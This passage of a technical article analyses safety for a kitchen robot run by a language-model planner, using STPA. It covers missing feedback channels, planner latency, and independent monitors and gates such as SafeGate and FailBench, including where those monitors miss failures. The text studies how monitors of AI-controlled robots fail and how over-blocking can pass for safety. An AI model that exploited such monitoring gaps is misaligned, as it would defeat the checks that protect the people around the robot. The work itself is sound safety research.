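| Motion controller | Motor torques | Joint angles, motor loads |

The stop button signals the motion controller directly, because an emergency stop shouldn't wait for a language model. Leveson and Thomas allow commands to skip levels like this. Khalastchi describes an office robot whose "stop" command could bypass the social planner in the same way.

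Drawing the control structure already reveals missing feedback from the hob. The burner skill can turn a knob and see its position, but once the robot drives away, nothing reports whether the burner is on. The owner can also turn the knobs, and the planner gets no message when this happens. Leveson and Thomas warn that when two controllers share a process without communicating, each may make wrong assumptions about what the other has done.

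### When each command would be unsafe

The table covers three commands, with the hazard in brackets.

| Type | Burner on | Navigate away | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | None of the three hazards | The robot stays in front of the hob when someone has to reach a burning cloth (flammable object) | A hand enters the arm's path (arm near a person) |
| Given | A cloth is lying on the burner (flammable object) | A burner is on and nobody else is watching it (unwatched burner) | The arm is holding a cloth over a lit burner (flammable object) |
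| Wrong time or order | Before the robot has cleared the hob (flammable object) | Before "burner off" has taken effect (unwatched burner) | After the arm has reached the hand (arm near a person) |
| Wrong duration | Does not apply | The robot keeps searching for the colander after the pan has boiled dry (unwatched burner) | The arm moves again while the hand is still there (arm near a person) |

"Burner on" is a single turn of a knob, so the last row doesn't apply to it. A full analysis would also have a column for "burner off". Giving a stop command can be hazardous, because an arm that freezes while holding a cloth over a hot burner keeps the cloth there. That entry is easy to overlook, since designers tend to treat stopping as the safe choice.

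The planner's command "burner on" is unsafe when a cloth is lying on the burner. Thomas's four classes of scenario suggest several ways a cloth could end up on a lit burner. The planner might have correct information about the cloth and light the burner anyway, as some planners in *ResponsibleRobotBench* cut fruit after identifying the danger to a person. The planner might give the command to light a clear burner, but the skill might turn the wrong knob. A child might turn a knob without any command from the robot. Or the planner's information might be wrong, which is the case we work through here.

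### The cloth on the burner

The robot is clearing the counter and has just put down a folded cotton dish cloth.

| Time | What happens | Cloth's place on the planner's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The gripper releases the cloth on a pile of plates next to the hob | In the gripper |
| 1 s | The cloth has been still for a second, so the place skill reports "done" | On the counter |
| 3 s | The cloth slides off the plates and onto the front burner, against the pan | On the counter |
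| 4 s | The planner commands "burner on" | On the counter |
| 10 s | The burner skill turns the knob to high and reports "done" | On the counter |
| 13 s | The planner sends the robot to the pantry | On the counter |
| 90 s | The cloth could be in flames | On the counter |

The last row uses a measurement from *Potential Ignition Sources from Residential Electric Cooktops*, in which Hanks (2012) timed how long common kitchen items took to ignite on electric hobs. The times below are for a cotton dish towel.

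| Setting | Coil hob | Ceramic-glass hob |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 min 20 s to 1 min 52 s | About 2½ to 3½ min |
| Medium | 5 min 32 s to 6 min 15 s | About 12 min |
| Low | No flames in 25 min | No flames in 25 min |

The shortest time, 80 seconds, is a reasonable worst case for this example, but it isn't a guaranteed minimum. Hanks tested the towel once on each size of burner at each setting. Two matching tests with cardboard on ceramic glass differed by more than a minute. A cloth might take longer to ignite if it only touches the edge of the burner, and less time if it falls on a burner that is already hot.

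Every part of the robot met its specification, so an engineer looking for a broken part after the fire wouldn't find one. The place skill had to release the cloth within 5 centimetres of the target and confirm that it lay still for a second. The planner had to keep a burner off if its list showed anything flammable on the hob. The burner skill had to turn the right knob to the right setting, and its camera was pointing at the knobs.

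The success signal was also true when the skill sent it. Two seconds later it was out of date, but the planner's list still gave "on the counter" as the cloth's current position. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and Khalastchi applies the term to robots. Like the Cruise software's record of a side impact, the entry didn't indicate how weak its evidence was. Even a photograph sent with the success signal wouldn't have helped, because it would have shown the cloth on the plates.

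### Six missing channels

The most obvious missing feedback is a report of side effects, meaning changes beyond the one the skill was supposed to make. Waiting longer after each placement would catch some of them. In *UniLM-Nav* (2026), some objects looked still after a robot released them but failed a stability test with limits on speed, rotation and duration. But a cloth can slide a minute later when someone slams the fridge door. A better safeguard is to look at the hob just before lighting it, as the model *HomeGuard* (2026) does by checking the area around a stove before a robot turns it on. The simulated tasks in *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026) include cooking tofu in a scene with a blanket or a bottle of oil. Such tasks would test this channel better if an object moved after the robot had checked the scene.

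The planner also gets no report of slip or uncertainty while a skill is running. *ProbeAct* (2026) shows how a robot could detect some of these problems. If the gripper closes completely, it is empty. If the arm rises and the object doesn't, the grasp has missed. If the gripper suddenly snaps shut while the arm is moving, the object has fallen out. The last signal comes too late for a pan of hot water, so the skill would need a force or touch sensor to detect that the pan was starting to tip. The skill should correct the grip itself, but it also needs to report the problem before the planner sends the robot across the room with the same pan. The survey by Kim, Park and colleagues lists this kind of intervention, triggered by uncertainty, as an immature area.

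The reason a lower layer stopped is missing too. "Failed" could mean that the gripper was empty, that a plate had snagged on something, or that a child's hand was in the way. Trying again makes sense if the gripper was empty, but in the other two cases it could break the plate or hit the child.

The planner's information can also be out of date. Khalastchi's office robot, Alice, was asked to tell a host when a visitor arrived. Alice announced the arrival about 90 seconds after the visitor came in, when the visitor was already standing next to the host. In the kitchen, the entry for the cloth was 9 seconds old when the burner came on. Khalastchi recommends storing a source, time, confidence and verification status with each claim, so that "the door was locked ten minutes ago" doesn't become "the door is locked". The designers of the kitchen robot could make any entry about the hob expire after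 a few seconds.

A fifth channel would show whether a cancellation took effect. Suppose the owner decides against boiling water just as the gripper is turning the knob. The planner cancels the skill and records the burner as off, but the knob has already reached medium. An acknowledgement like the one Negri proposed for Amazon's robot would confirm only that the cancellation had arrived. The channel should therefore report the position of the knob or, better, the power going to the burner.

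Finally, the planner needs information about processes that continue after the robot leaves. Researchers have started to test for this. In *IS-Bench* (2025), turning on a stove creates a safety goal to turn it off later. *CAPSafe* (2026) checks the kitchen for remaining hazards, such as a lit burner, when the task ends. *SPOC* (2026) is stricter and requires the robot to turn off fire-risk appliances within a set number of steps. But a limit on steps doesn't limit time, and a single "navigate" step could last longer than the 80 seconds it takes for a cloth to catch fire.

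The next table compares these channels with four published systems. A dash means that the planner's regular feedback has no such channel.

| Channel | SayCan | Inner Monologue | PEACE | KnowBody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | – | Partly, in the object list | Partly, in the object list after a failure | Partly, if the new images show them |
| Slip or uncertainty | – | – | – | Partly, after each batch of movements |
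| Why a lower layer stopped | – | Only if a person explains | Partly, in failure reports | Partly, in the status and measured movement |
| Age of information | – | – | – | New images after each batch, but no expiry rule |
| Whether a cancel took effect | – | – | – | – |
| Processes still running | – | – | – | Only if the cameras show them |

The gaps in the last two rows are partly due to the tasks. Not much keeps running after a robot fetches a drink or pushes an apple, so the designers had little need for a report on what was still on. The same planner would need such a report once someone added "burner on" to its skills.

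Better feedback may still reach the planner too late. The reference system of Zhang and colleagues gives the planner feedback on which actions the robot has executed and how the task turned out. But it predicts hazards at planning steps, so a danger that arises while the robot is executing a skill may not be identified until the next planning step.

### How much time a controller has

A controller can prevent a harm only if it has enough time. In the worst case, the following must hold:

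$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{report}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

The time to harm, $t_{\text{harm}}$, starts when the hazard arises. Detection includes any wait before a sensor next covers the hazard's location. Action ends when the hazard is over, which may be well after the controller sends its command.

Suppose the arm is moving at 0.5 metres a second and a hand appears 30 centimetres in front of it. The arm will reach the hand in 0.6 seconds. Detecting the hand takes 0.1 seconds, reporting it 0.05 and braking 0.2. If the planner has to decide whether to stop, its 3-second call brings the total to 3.35 seconds. The arm could travel 1.5 metres during that call.

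If the motion controller decides in 0.01 seconds, the total is 0.36 seconds. The arm travels 8 centimetres before it starts to brake and another 5 while braking, so it stops 17 centimetres short of the hand. A learned controller can also be fast enough. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) measured about 158 milliseconds for a full cycle of a vision-language-action model with a component that predicts movement. The arm would travel about 8 centimetres in that time.

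But if the hand is moving towards the arm at 1 metre a second, they meet in 0.2 seconds, and even the motion controller is too slow. The designers then have to make the arm slow down or keep further away whenever someone is nearby.

The robot has more time to deal with the cloth. Suppose a camera on the kitchen wall checks the hob every 10 seconds and takes 1 second to send a report. The robot needs 20 seconds to return from the pantry and 10 to turn the knob. With the 3-second planner call, the total is 44 seconds, well under the 80-second limit. Without the wall camera, nothing detects the cloth until the robot comes back with the colander, and the condition fails if its return takes more than 80 seconds.

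Three seconds is optimistic for a planner call. *MAESTRO* (2025), in which a coding agent directs robot modules, recorded an average of 15.5 seconds over 509 replanning calls, and its slowest planning call took 77.6 seconds. *VLCP* (2026), in which a model rewrites the robot's control program as it works, had a median of 18.8 seconds. *HiMe* (2026) measured medians of 6 to 7 seconds for planners running locally and 38.6 seconds for one reached over the internet. In *Replanning Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks with Vision-Language Models via Semantic and Physical Dual-Correction* (2026), choosing an action and checking it took about 30 seconds.

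| Planner call | Time | Arm's travel at 0.5 m/s | Time to switch off the burner from the pantry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen example | 3 s | 1.5 m | 44 s |
| *HiMe*, local | 6–7 s | 3–3.5 m | 47–48 s |
| *MAESTRO*, average | 15.5 s | 7.8 m | 57 s |
| *VLCP*, median | 18.8 s | 9.4 m | 60 s |
| Dual-correction system | 30 s | 15 m | 71 s |
| *HiMe*, remote | 38.6 s | 19 m | 80 s |
| *MAESTRO*, slowest | 77.6 s | 39 m | 119 s |

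The longer distances only mean that the arm would have finished its movement before the planner decided anything. Holding the arm still during each call would avoid much of that problem, but the burner would keep heating. Even a total just under 80 seconds isn't safe, because a coil stays hot for a while after someone switches it off.

### Which layer should keep each constraint

A constraint belongs in a layer that has both the time and the information to enforce it. The motion controller is fast enough to stop for a hand, but it can't tell a cotton cloth from a metal trivet. The planner is slower but comparatively good at recognising hazards that depend on the meaning of a situation, such as a blanket on a heater. Sinha and colleagues observe that these hazards usually leave more time before the harm than purely physical ones, which suits a slow planner.

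| Constraint | Layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the arm before it touches anyone | Motion controller, with its own proximity sensor | The planner is far too slow |
| Tighten the grip when a pan slips | Skill | A dropped pan hits the floor in under half a second |
| Light a burner only if the area around it is clear | A check outside the planner, using a new image | The planner's list may be out of date |
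| Leave a lit burner only if something else is watching it | A fixed rule outside the planner | The rule is simple once the hob reports its state |
| Cut the heat before anything catches fire | The hob | It works when the robot is away, stuck or switched off |
| Decide whether to wait, ask or do without the colander | Planner or owner | The answer depends on what the task is for |

A hob that limits its own temperature may be the strongest protection against the cloth fire. Hanks also tested a coil hob with a plate and sensor that kept the temperature to about 370°C, and nothing ignited on any setting. A contractor for CPSC, the US consumer safety regulator, developed controls that cap the pan's temperature at 371°C (700°F) without noticeably slowing cooking or spoiling the food. Standards for preventing ignition on hobs have existed for more than a decade, according to NIST's *Investigation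 of Residential Cooktop Ignition Prevention Technologies*.

With a hob like this, there would probably be no fire even if the planner were wrong about the cloth. An analyst should still keep "burner on" in the table, because the sensor could fail or the robot could work in a kitchen with an older hob. But someone who analysed only the robot could spend months improving the planner and never consider replacing the hob.

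### Richer reports and closer links between layers

Adding more values to the success signal is a fairly easy improvement. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), a model that judges robot attempts from images, can label a result as partial or unconfirmed. Under its instructions, a command or an agent's claim doesn't count as visual proof. The instructions also distinguish between ways of losing an object, such as closing the gripper on nothing, pinching the object too shallowly or letting it slip while carrying it. A planner could respond differently to each.

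The sensors a success report should rely on depend on the skill. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied simulated attempts that the robot's own check had reported as successes, some of which had actually failed. Readings from the robot's own body were enough to detect nearly all the false successes when it passed a cube from one arm to the other, but vision was also needed when it inserted a peg.

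For the cloth, however, even a perfect report at the end of the place skill would be too old to rely on by the time the burner came on. The planner would need another report just before "burner on", or a rule that makes the first one expire.

Closer coupling of the layers could help by passing more information from the planner to the skills. The planner's instruction to the place skill was to put the cloth on the counter, but it left out that the planner was about to light the burner next to the counter. If the instruction had included "and keep it away from the hob", the skill could have put the cloth at the far end. This would have required a few extra words and no new sensors, although the skill would have to be able to act on those words.

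Designers can also make the planner check the results more often. The model in *VLCP* sees the result after every 50 control steps, which gives it about 10 chances to correct the program in a 500-step attempt. Shorter blocks would reveal failures sooner but require more calls, at almost 19 seconds each. *GT-VLA* (2026) instead calls its large model only once to plan the task and once for each skill, and leaves the rest to local modules that take tens of milliseconds.

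A middle course is to have a language model adjust the instructions to a VLA as the robot moves. The robot in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) could replan 3.6 times a second this way, and most of the added delay came from generating text. At 0.5 metres a second, the arm would travel 14 centimetres between updates. Updates at that rate could be fast enough to correct a grasp, but they leave little room to stop for a person's hand. If designers merge the layers completely, there is also no "burner on" command for a separate check to block.

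### Independent monitors

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety checks should be separate from the models that control the robot. It argues that a safe robot must respect physical limits, make decisions that suit the situation, and behave in ways people expect and accept, and that no single mechanism can ensure all three. For example, a collision filter can't tell when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a model that can tell may be too slow to prevent a collision.

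They consider the alternative of training the model to be safe, and accept that this improves its usual behaviour. But if the model makes a mistake in an unfamiliar situation, nothing stops the bad command from reaching the motors.

In their design, monitors examine what the robot perceives, plans and is about to do, and pass risk estimates to two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan and request a new one, or prompt the user to clarify what they meant. The action gate can change or block movements just before they reach the motors. The gates shouldn't share parameters or training objectives with the planner, and should share as little training data as possible. Each part has its own function, so engineers can test and replace it separately.

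The two gates also have to work together. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a simple rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan and leave the robot standing there with the pan. Kim, Chen and colleagues prefer a design in which the monitor defines an area around the child that the robot must avoid. The action gate then increases the minimum distance from 0.3 metres to 1 metre, slows the robot and sends it to a more distant counter. The decision gate intervenes only if the action gate can't keep that distance.

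In the cloth example, the decision gate will approve "burner on" if it checks the command against the planner's list, because the list is wrong. The gate needs its own recent view of the hob. Kim, Chen and colleagues propose separate sensors for monitors, and this example suggests that such sensors matter more than a second model.

A gate is less useful when the danger comes from a missing command. If the planner never sends "burner off", the gate has nothing to block. Blocking "navigate away" while a burner is on would partly solve this, but the burner would still stay on if the robot broke down next to the hob. The kitchen therefore needs a device that can turn the burner off without a command, such as a timer on the hob.

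The paper doesn't quite establish that modular guardrails are "necessary", as its title claims. It is a position paper that argues from gaps in the alternatives, and it doesn't report any tests comparing robots with and without the design. In the kitchen, a temperature-limited hob could prevent the fire without either gate. The case for modular guardrails is stronger for a robot that has to deal with hot pans, children and knives, because no single device covers all of them.

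Kim, Chen and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. The decision gate may itself rely on a large, slow model, so they suggest that the action gate make cautious adjustments while the robot waits. Models from different companies may also share training data and make the same mistakes.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) provides some evidence on how well such monitors work. It tested whether 13 models could tell from recordings if a robot's attempt had succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best model reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on successes and on failures, so a model can't do well by always giving the more common answer. The models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but scored close to chance when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, no model exceeded 0.60.

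To see what 0.77 would mean for the kitchen robot, suppose that it puts down 1,000 objects and 50 placements fail. A monitor that is right 77% of the time on both successes and failures would catch about 38 of the failures and miss 12. It would also raise nearly 220 false alarms. In practice, the balance might be worse for safety, because the models tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. (The 13 models didn't include the strongest ones of 2026, which may do better.)

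Navasardyan and colleagues found that combining monitors helped little, although the errors of any two models overlapped by only 28% on average. A majority vote among the best three models scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best model alone, at about three times the cost. Cropping the images to the part that showed the result raised the best model's score by 2.3 points. A monitor that only had to look at the hob could also use cropped images. The team did not use the force and sound recordings that some of the sources contained, although these might be better evidence of contact.

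In *MAESTRO*, a model took a quarter of a second to check whether a step had succeeded, so the kitchen robot could run a check after every skill. Speed is less of an obstacle than deciding whether the planner should trust the result.

### A hazard created by more feedback

Suppose the designers add the wall camera, which reports anything flammable on the hob, and a slip sensor that sends the planner a message whenever an object shifts in the gripper. Because the camera now monitors the hob, the fixed rule allows the robot to leave the kitchen while the water heats.

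The robot picks up the colander, which is full of loose lids. They rattle, and the slip sensor sends the planner a message every 2 seconds. The planner takes 3 seconds over each message and handles them in order. After 90 seconds, it has received 45 messages and handled 30, so 15 are waiting. At that moment, the planner receives the wall camera's report that the cloth is on the lit burner, where it slid 11 seconds earlier.

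| Stage | Empty queue | 15 slip messages waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The camera detects the cloth | 10 s | 10 s |
| The report reaches the planner | 1 s | 1 s |
| The report waits in the queue | 0 s | 45 s |
| The planner decides | 3 s | 3 s |
| The robot returns and turns the knob | 30 s | 30 s |
| Total | 44 s | 89 s |

The planner now gives "burner off" too late, although every message was true and every sensor worked. Waymo's remote operators had a similar problem during the San Francisco blackout, when requests came in faster than they could answer them. Restarting the planner whenever a new message arrives would be even worse, because with a message every 2 seconds and a decision that takes 3 seconds, it would never finish.

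Designers could keep only the latest slip message and move reports about the hob to the front of the queue. In Khalastchi's review method, the analyst checks whether a remedy could cause the opposite error, and this one could. If the wall camera mistook steam for a cloth, its reports would keep interrupting the planner, which might then fail to respond to a real slip while the robot was carrying something heavier than a colander. The remedy therefore creates a new command, "interrupt the planner", and the analyst has to add it to the table and work out when it would be unsafe.

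## Hazard analysis written by language models, and its quality

The kitchen analysis covered a robot with only six commands and worked through three of them in its table. A company that wants to sell such a robot could object that STPA is slow, needs experts and assumes a fixed design, while owners will ask the robot for things nobody listed in advance.

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) estimates the workload. Each command can have four types of unsafe control action, and each of those can have four types of loss scenario, so a system with 20 commands could have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 scenarios. The number of scenarios grows linearly, by 16 per command, not exponentially as the paper warns. By the same count, the kitchen robot would need at most 96 scenarios, which a small team could write. Repeating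 the analysis for 100 household tasks would produce up to 9,600, too many for anyone to review properly.

STPA can also be quicker than the objection suggests. Thomas and Young report that the US Air Force took about one to two weeks, including training, to apply it to an AI-flown aircraft before a flight test. The design does not have to stay fixed either. *Leveraging Simulation and Automation for STPA* (2026) treats the method as iterative and links scenarios to a simulation so that engineers can recheck them after a design change.

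### Analysing the skills once, or every task

Tasks that nobody listed are a harder problem than cost. One answer is to analyse the commands the planner sends to its skills, instead of the tasks. For example, the command "burner on" is unsafe when there is a cloth on the burner, whether the owner wants tea or pasta. The team would have to repeat the analysis only when it added or changed a skill.

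But some hazards depend on what the task is for. Suppose the owner says "bring the bottle from the fridge to the person in the bedroom". The robot could navigate, pick and place correctly and still deliver something the person must not drink. The analyst can add a general entry for handing over an object that is dangerous to the recipient, but something still has to judge whether it applies to this bottle and this person.

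The other answer is to automate the analysis and run it for each task. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues that language models could help keep the effort manageable. SafeGate, which Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues describe in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, does something similar for robots.

### How SafeGate checks a command

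SafeGate gives a language model the user's command and information about the scene, the person, and the robot's abilities. The model looks for four categories of hazard, adapted from two international safety standards. It considers each category for the command alone, then with the scene added, then with the person added too, which makes the 12 cells in the table. The command in the table is one of the team's examples, but the entries are hypothetical.

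| "Bring the hot coffee to my daughter" | Command alone | With the scene | With the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Coffee can scald | Toys on the floor could make the robot spill it | Her age is unknown |
| Psychological | None obvious | The robot enters her bedroom unannounced | She may be afraid of the robot |
| Operational | The robot must keep an open cup level | A closed door blocks the route | She may be unable to take the cup from the gripper |
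| Consequential | The cup stays hot after the robot leaves | A toddler could reach the table | She may drink it too soon |

The model also lists unknown facts and marks the ones that are critical to safety. SafeGate then matches each hazard to a template, written by people, that contains the conditions for preventing it. Fixed rules make the final decision:

- SafeGate rejects the command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard, as with throwing a knife at someone.
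- It asks the user if a critical fact is missing, if it is unclear whether a severe hazard is preventable, or if the model is unsure about a critical hazard.
- It holds the command if a hazard matches no template, and asks the user to create one.
- Otherwise, it authorises the command and issues a contract.

The contract contains conditions that must hold throughout the task, conditions for particular actions, and conditions that trigger a halt. Software checks the plan against the contract before the robot moves, and a runtime monitor checks it during the task.

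Asking users to create templates is risky because a homeowner may not know how to prevent an unfamiliar hazard. The monitor checks conditions before and after each action but not during it, so it could miss a child who walks in while the robot is carrying a pan. After a halt, the monitor also rejects every later action, so if the arm stopped while holding a cloth over a lit burner, the planner could not move the cloth or turn off the heat.

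### SafeGate's results

Obi and colleagues tested the decision stage on 230 synthetic commands. They compared SafeGate with SELP and RoboGuard, two systems that check plans against written constraints, and with two language models that judged each command from a single prompt. SafeGate, SELP and RoboGuard all used GPT-4o.

| System | Safe commands accepted | Unsafe commands accepted | Ambiguous commands queried |
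|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 92.8% | 0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 51.8% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0% | 0% | 71.7% |
| SELP | 85.5% | 26.0% | Cannot query |
| RoboGuard | 74.7% | 39.0% | Cannot query |

SafeGate accepted 77 of the 83 safe commands and none of the 100 unsafe ones, though its true rate of accepting unsafe commands could still be as high as about 3% (at 95% confidence). GPT-4o alone blocked unsafe commands just as well but accepted barely half of the safe ones.

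SafeGate did much worse on ambiguous commands, for which the correct response was to ask for more information. It asked in 13 of 46 cases, while GPT-4o asked in 42. Obi and colleagues accept that this needs work. They suggest that SafeGate used reasoning to resolve some of the cases where it didn't ask, but reasoning can't reveal what is in an unlabelled bottle. SafeGate's F1 score of 97.1% excludes the ambiguous commands. The score combines the share of unsafe commands it blocked with the share of its blocks that were justified.

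In 30 simulated scenarios, all hazardous, SafeGate blocked every task and RoboGuard allowed 28. A program that refused everything would have matched SafeGate's result. SafeGate let no task start, so the simulation didn't test the contracts or the monitor. The team tried those on a real robot and found them useful, but gives no figures. The team also wrote the test commands and the original templates, so commands from another team would be a tougher test.

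Unlike STPA, SafeGate examines the task rather than the control structure. For the pan of water, SafeGate would probably require the area around the burner to be clear, but the robot would still light the burner if the monitor relied on the planner's outdated list. An STPA analyst would have asked how the list gets updated. SafeGate's operational category includes sensor limitations, so the model might identify the problem if the description of the robot made it apparent. The two methods could complement each other, since SafeGate can identify which conditions matter for a new task and an STPA done in advance can establish whether the robot can observe them.

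### Early tests of STPA by language models

In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), Qi, Zhao and colleagues had ChatGPT analyse a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. They compared the unsafe control actions ChatGPT identified with those in published analyses by human experts, and two expert teams checked the results.

When ChatGPT did the whole analysis from one brief request, it missed some of the experts' entries. When the team prompted it one step at a time, it found all of them and more. It did best when experts reviewed each answer and used it to write the next question. This also took the most skill and time, so some of the improvement may have come from the experts.

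The wording of the prompt also affected the results. A prompt in STPA's format raised the share of correct entries by about 9 percentage points over a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct entries per command than a general prompt asking ChatGPT to act as a safety expert. Comparing prompts only by their share of correct entries would therefore favor the one that found fewer.

Thomas (2024) got worse results in *Using ChatGPT to do STPA*. Thomas uploaded the *STPA Handbook* and asked for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. ChatGPT listed component malfunctions as hazards, a mistake similar to listing "brake failure". Thomas needed two hours and 22 rounds of correction to get two acceptable hazards, while a person learning STPA typically needs one to three rounds. This was one session with simple prompts, so it is weak evidence of the best that ChatGPT could have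 done in 2024, and weaker evidence of what newer models can do. Thomas's more lasting concern is that most of the wrong answers would probably have looked reasonable to someone without STPA training.

### The 78% and 98% ratings

Raeisdanaei and colleagues reported much better results a year later. They gave GPT-4o the handbook's diagram of an airliner's wheel brakes, along with losses, hazards and examples, and asked for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. People familiar with STPA rated 39 of the unsafe control actions (78%) and 49 of the scenarios (98%) as correct and useful.

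The unsafe control actions that the paper prints are sensible, such as braking during the takeoff roll. But 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned unrelated hazards, such as a satellite that can't collect data, because the list of hazards included some from the handbook's other examples. The raters marked all 22 as correct and useful, although the team had defined an incorrect scenario as one that doesn't pertain to the system. If these 22 are counted as incorrect, the share of scenarios that are correct and useful falls from 98% to 54%.

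The 54% figure may be too high. None of the five scenarios printed in the paper explains why the brake controller would give a wrong command, which is the main purpose of this step. They include a failed wing structure and a malfunctioning autopilot. Raeisdanaei and colleagues defend the unrelated scenarios by noting, correctly, that a scenario can lead to a hazard without an unsafe command, but this doesn't make a satellite's radio relevant to an aircraft's brakes.

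The ratings also don't measure what GPT-4o missed. A list of 50 correct entries could omit the one that causes the accident. The team acknowledges that the model may have seen the example in training, because the handbook is public. The tool was more convincing as a checker. When it compared hazards with losses, it found that the handbook had not linked the hazard of exposing a bystander to radiation with the loss of injuring them.

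Other results from the same period are less favourable. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) compared ChatGPT and Gemini working alone on STPA and on FRAM, a method that examines how ordinary variations in a system's functions combine. ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive, but neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its earlier answers, which is a serious weakness in STPA because each step builds on the one before. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) tested models on HAZOP, the procedure from the chemical industry, and found that only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

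### A tool that analysed itself

In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (July 2026), Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues use ordinary software to structure the analysis by creating a slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't silently skip one. But if the model leaves a controller out of the control structure, the software creates no slots for that controller's commands.

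Researchers had five language models analyze an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone's landing system. The number of unsafe control actions identified per system ranged from 45 with GPT-4o to 183 with Claude Sonnet 4. A longer list isn't necessarily better, and no safety engineers scored the analyses independently.

The team then applied STPA to the tool itself, treating the language model, the automatic checks and the on-call engineer as controllers. The team used the hazards to derive eight principles for running such a tool, such as logging every call to the model. To test these principles, it had language models analyse the tool, then searched their analyses for matching keywords. The analyses by Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together matched all eight principles, while those by GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini matched three.

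The team concludes that the models' ability is the limiting factor. But the prompt contained the eight principles, so the stronger models didn't have to discover them. Without the principles in the prompt, the weaker pair matched an average of 4.7 principles over three runs, more than with the full list. The count seems to depend partly on how much the models write and which words they use.

### How well people do it

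Human analysts can also do STPA badly, so it would be unfair to compare these models with an ideal analyst. Thomas and Young audited a project that had run for several years on an information system whose failure would have serious consequences. Of the 70 items in the audit, 57 scored zero out of three, ten scored one, one scored two, and two didn't apply, so the team fully met none of the requirements. The team used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. Thomas has the same worry about ChatGPT's answers, which can look like STPA to anyone who doesn't know it well.

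The audit covered a single troubled project and measured compliance with the standard, not how many hazards the team missed. Still, it suggests that an untrained team might not notice if a language model did the work badly. Thomas and Young recommend two to five days of training, an experienced facilitator and a written plan for the STPA.

SAE J3307, the standard they judge against, covers all three. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) is 42 pages long, and buyers and regulators can require it in contracts. Vernacchia (2025) writes in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that practitioners from more than 47 companies developed it over five years. The standard sets out the objectives, activities and required documents for each part of STPA's four steps. A companion guide, J3187, covers how to do the work.

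STPA documents make it easier to spot a missing step, but language models are good at producing such documents. Siddique (2026) points out in *The Competence Shadow* that two hazard tables can look identical even if one reflects careful human thought and the other is a model's draft that someone skimmed. An auditor would need to know who wrote each entry and whether anyone had looked for hazards before seeing the model's list.

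Siddique argues that reading the model's list first narrows what people look for. An engineer who starts from a list of collisions and mechanical failures may never consider how a person with dementia would react to a care robot. Suppose that a person working alone finds a share $h$ of the hazards, a model finds a share $a$, and the person gets a fraction $t$ of the normal time. The shares they find together are then

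$$Q_{\text{model first}} = a + (1-a)\,s\,t\,h, \qquad Q_{\text{person first}} = t\,h + (1-t\,h)\,r\,a$$

Here $s$ is the share of the person's ability that remains after they read the model's list, and $r$ accounts for the model copying the person's approach and the person rejecting some of its suggestions. The table uses Siddique's illustrative values of $h=0.85$, $a=0.65$, $s=0.168$ and $r=0.49$, which nobody has measured.

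| Who analyses first | Normal time | 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Person, without a model | 85% | 51% |
| Model, then a person reviews | 70% | 68% |
| Person, then a model adds to the list | 90% | 67% |

Siddique gives 68% for the model going first, assuming that managers have cut the time, and 90% for the person going first, assuming that they haven't. With the same cut, the person going first has no advantage. The case for letting people start therefore depends on managers not using the model as a reason to shorten the work.

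### Finding gaps in its own feedback

A designer could also ask the robot's planner what information it lacks, which seems worth doing before the robot goes on sale. GPT-4o queried most of the ambiguous commands in the SafeGate test, so a model can identify missing information such as the contents of a bottle. It could probably also identify the need for a recent view of the hob before lighting a burner.

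Language models have more trouble finding a gap when the description gives no hint of it. Tetteh and colleagues gave their weaker pair of models descriptions of the same tool in 66 and 490 words. The models matched four of the eight principles from the short description and all eight from the long one. The short description omitted the part of the tool that compares several models' answers, and the analysis missed the principle about comparing them. A designer who never thought of reporting the burner's state would probably leave it out of the robot's description too. The designer should therefore give the model the actual list of messages between the layers and a checklist of channels to look for.

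During operation, reasoning can't replace a missing feedback channel. The kitchen planner could at best recognise that the "done" message for the cloth was old and request a new picture, but taking one requires a camera that can see the hob and a command for using it.

Thomas sketched a small STPA of a person supervising ChatGPT that also applies to robots. The supervisor is a controller who can accept or correct ChatGPT's results, and the feedback the supervisor receives includes ChatGPT's own assurances. ChatGPT could accurately recite the handbook's common mistakes while wrongly claiming to have avoided them. A robot's planner that reports "the hob is clear" without taking a new image would be giving the same kind of assurance.

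Researchers could test this directly by removing one feedback channel at a time from a complete robot design and asking the planner's model what is missing. They would count the gaps it found, the gaps it missed and the false alarms. None of the studies above did this. In the meantime, an engineer can check any gap the planner reports against the robot's wiring and software, but a report of no gaps isn't evidence that the feedback is complete.
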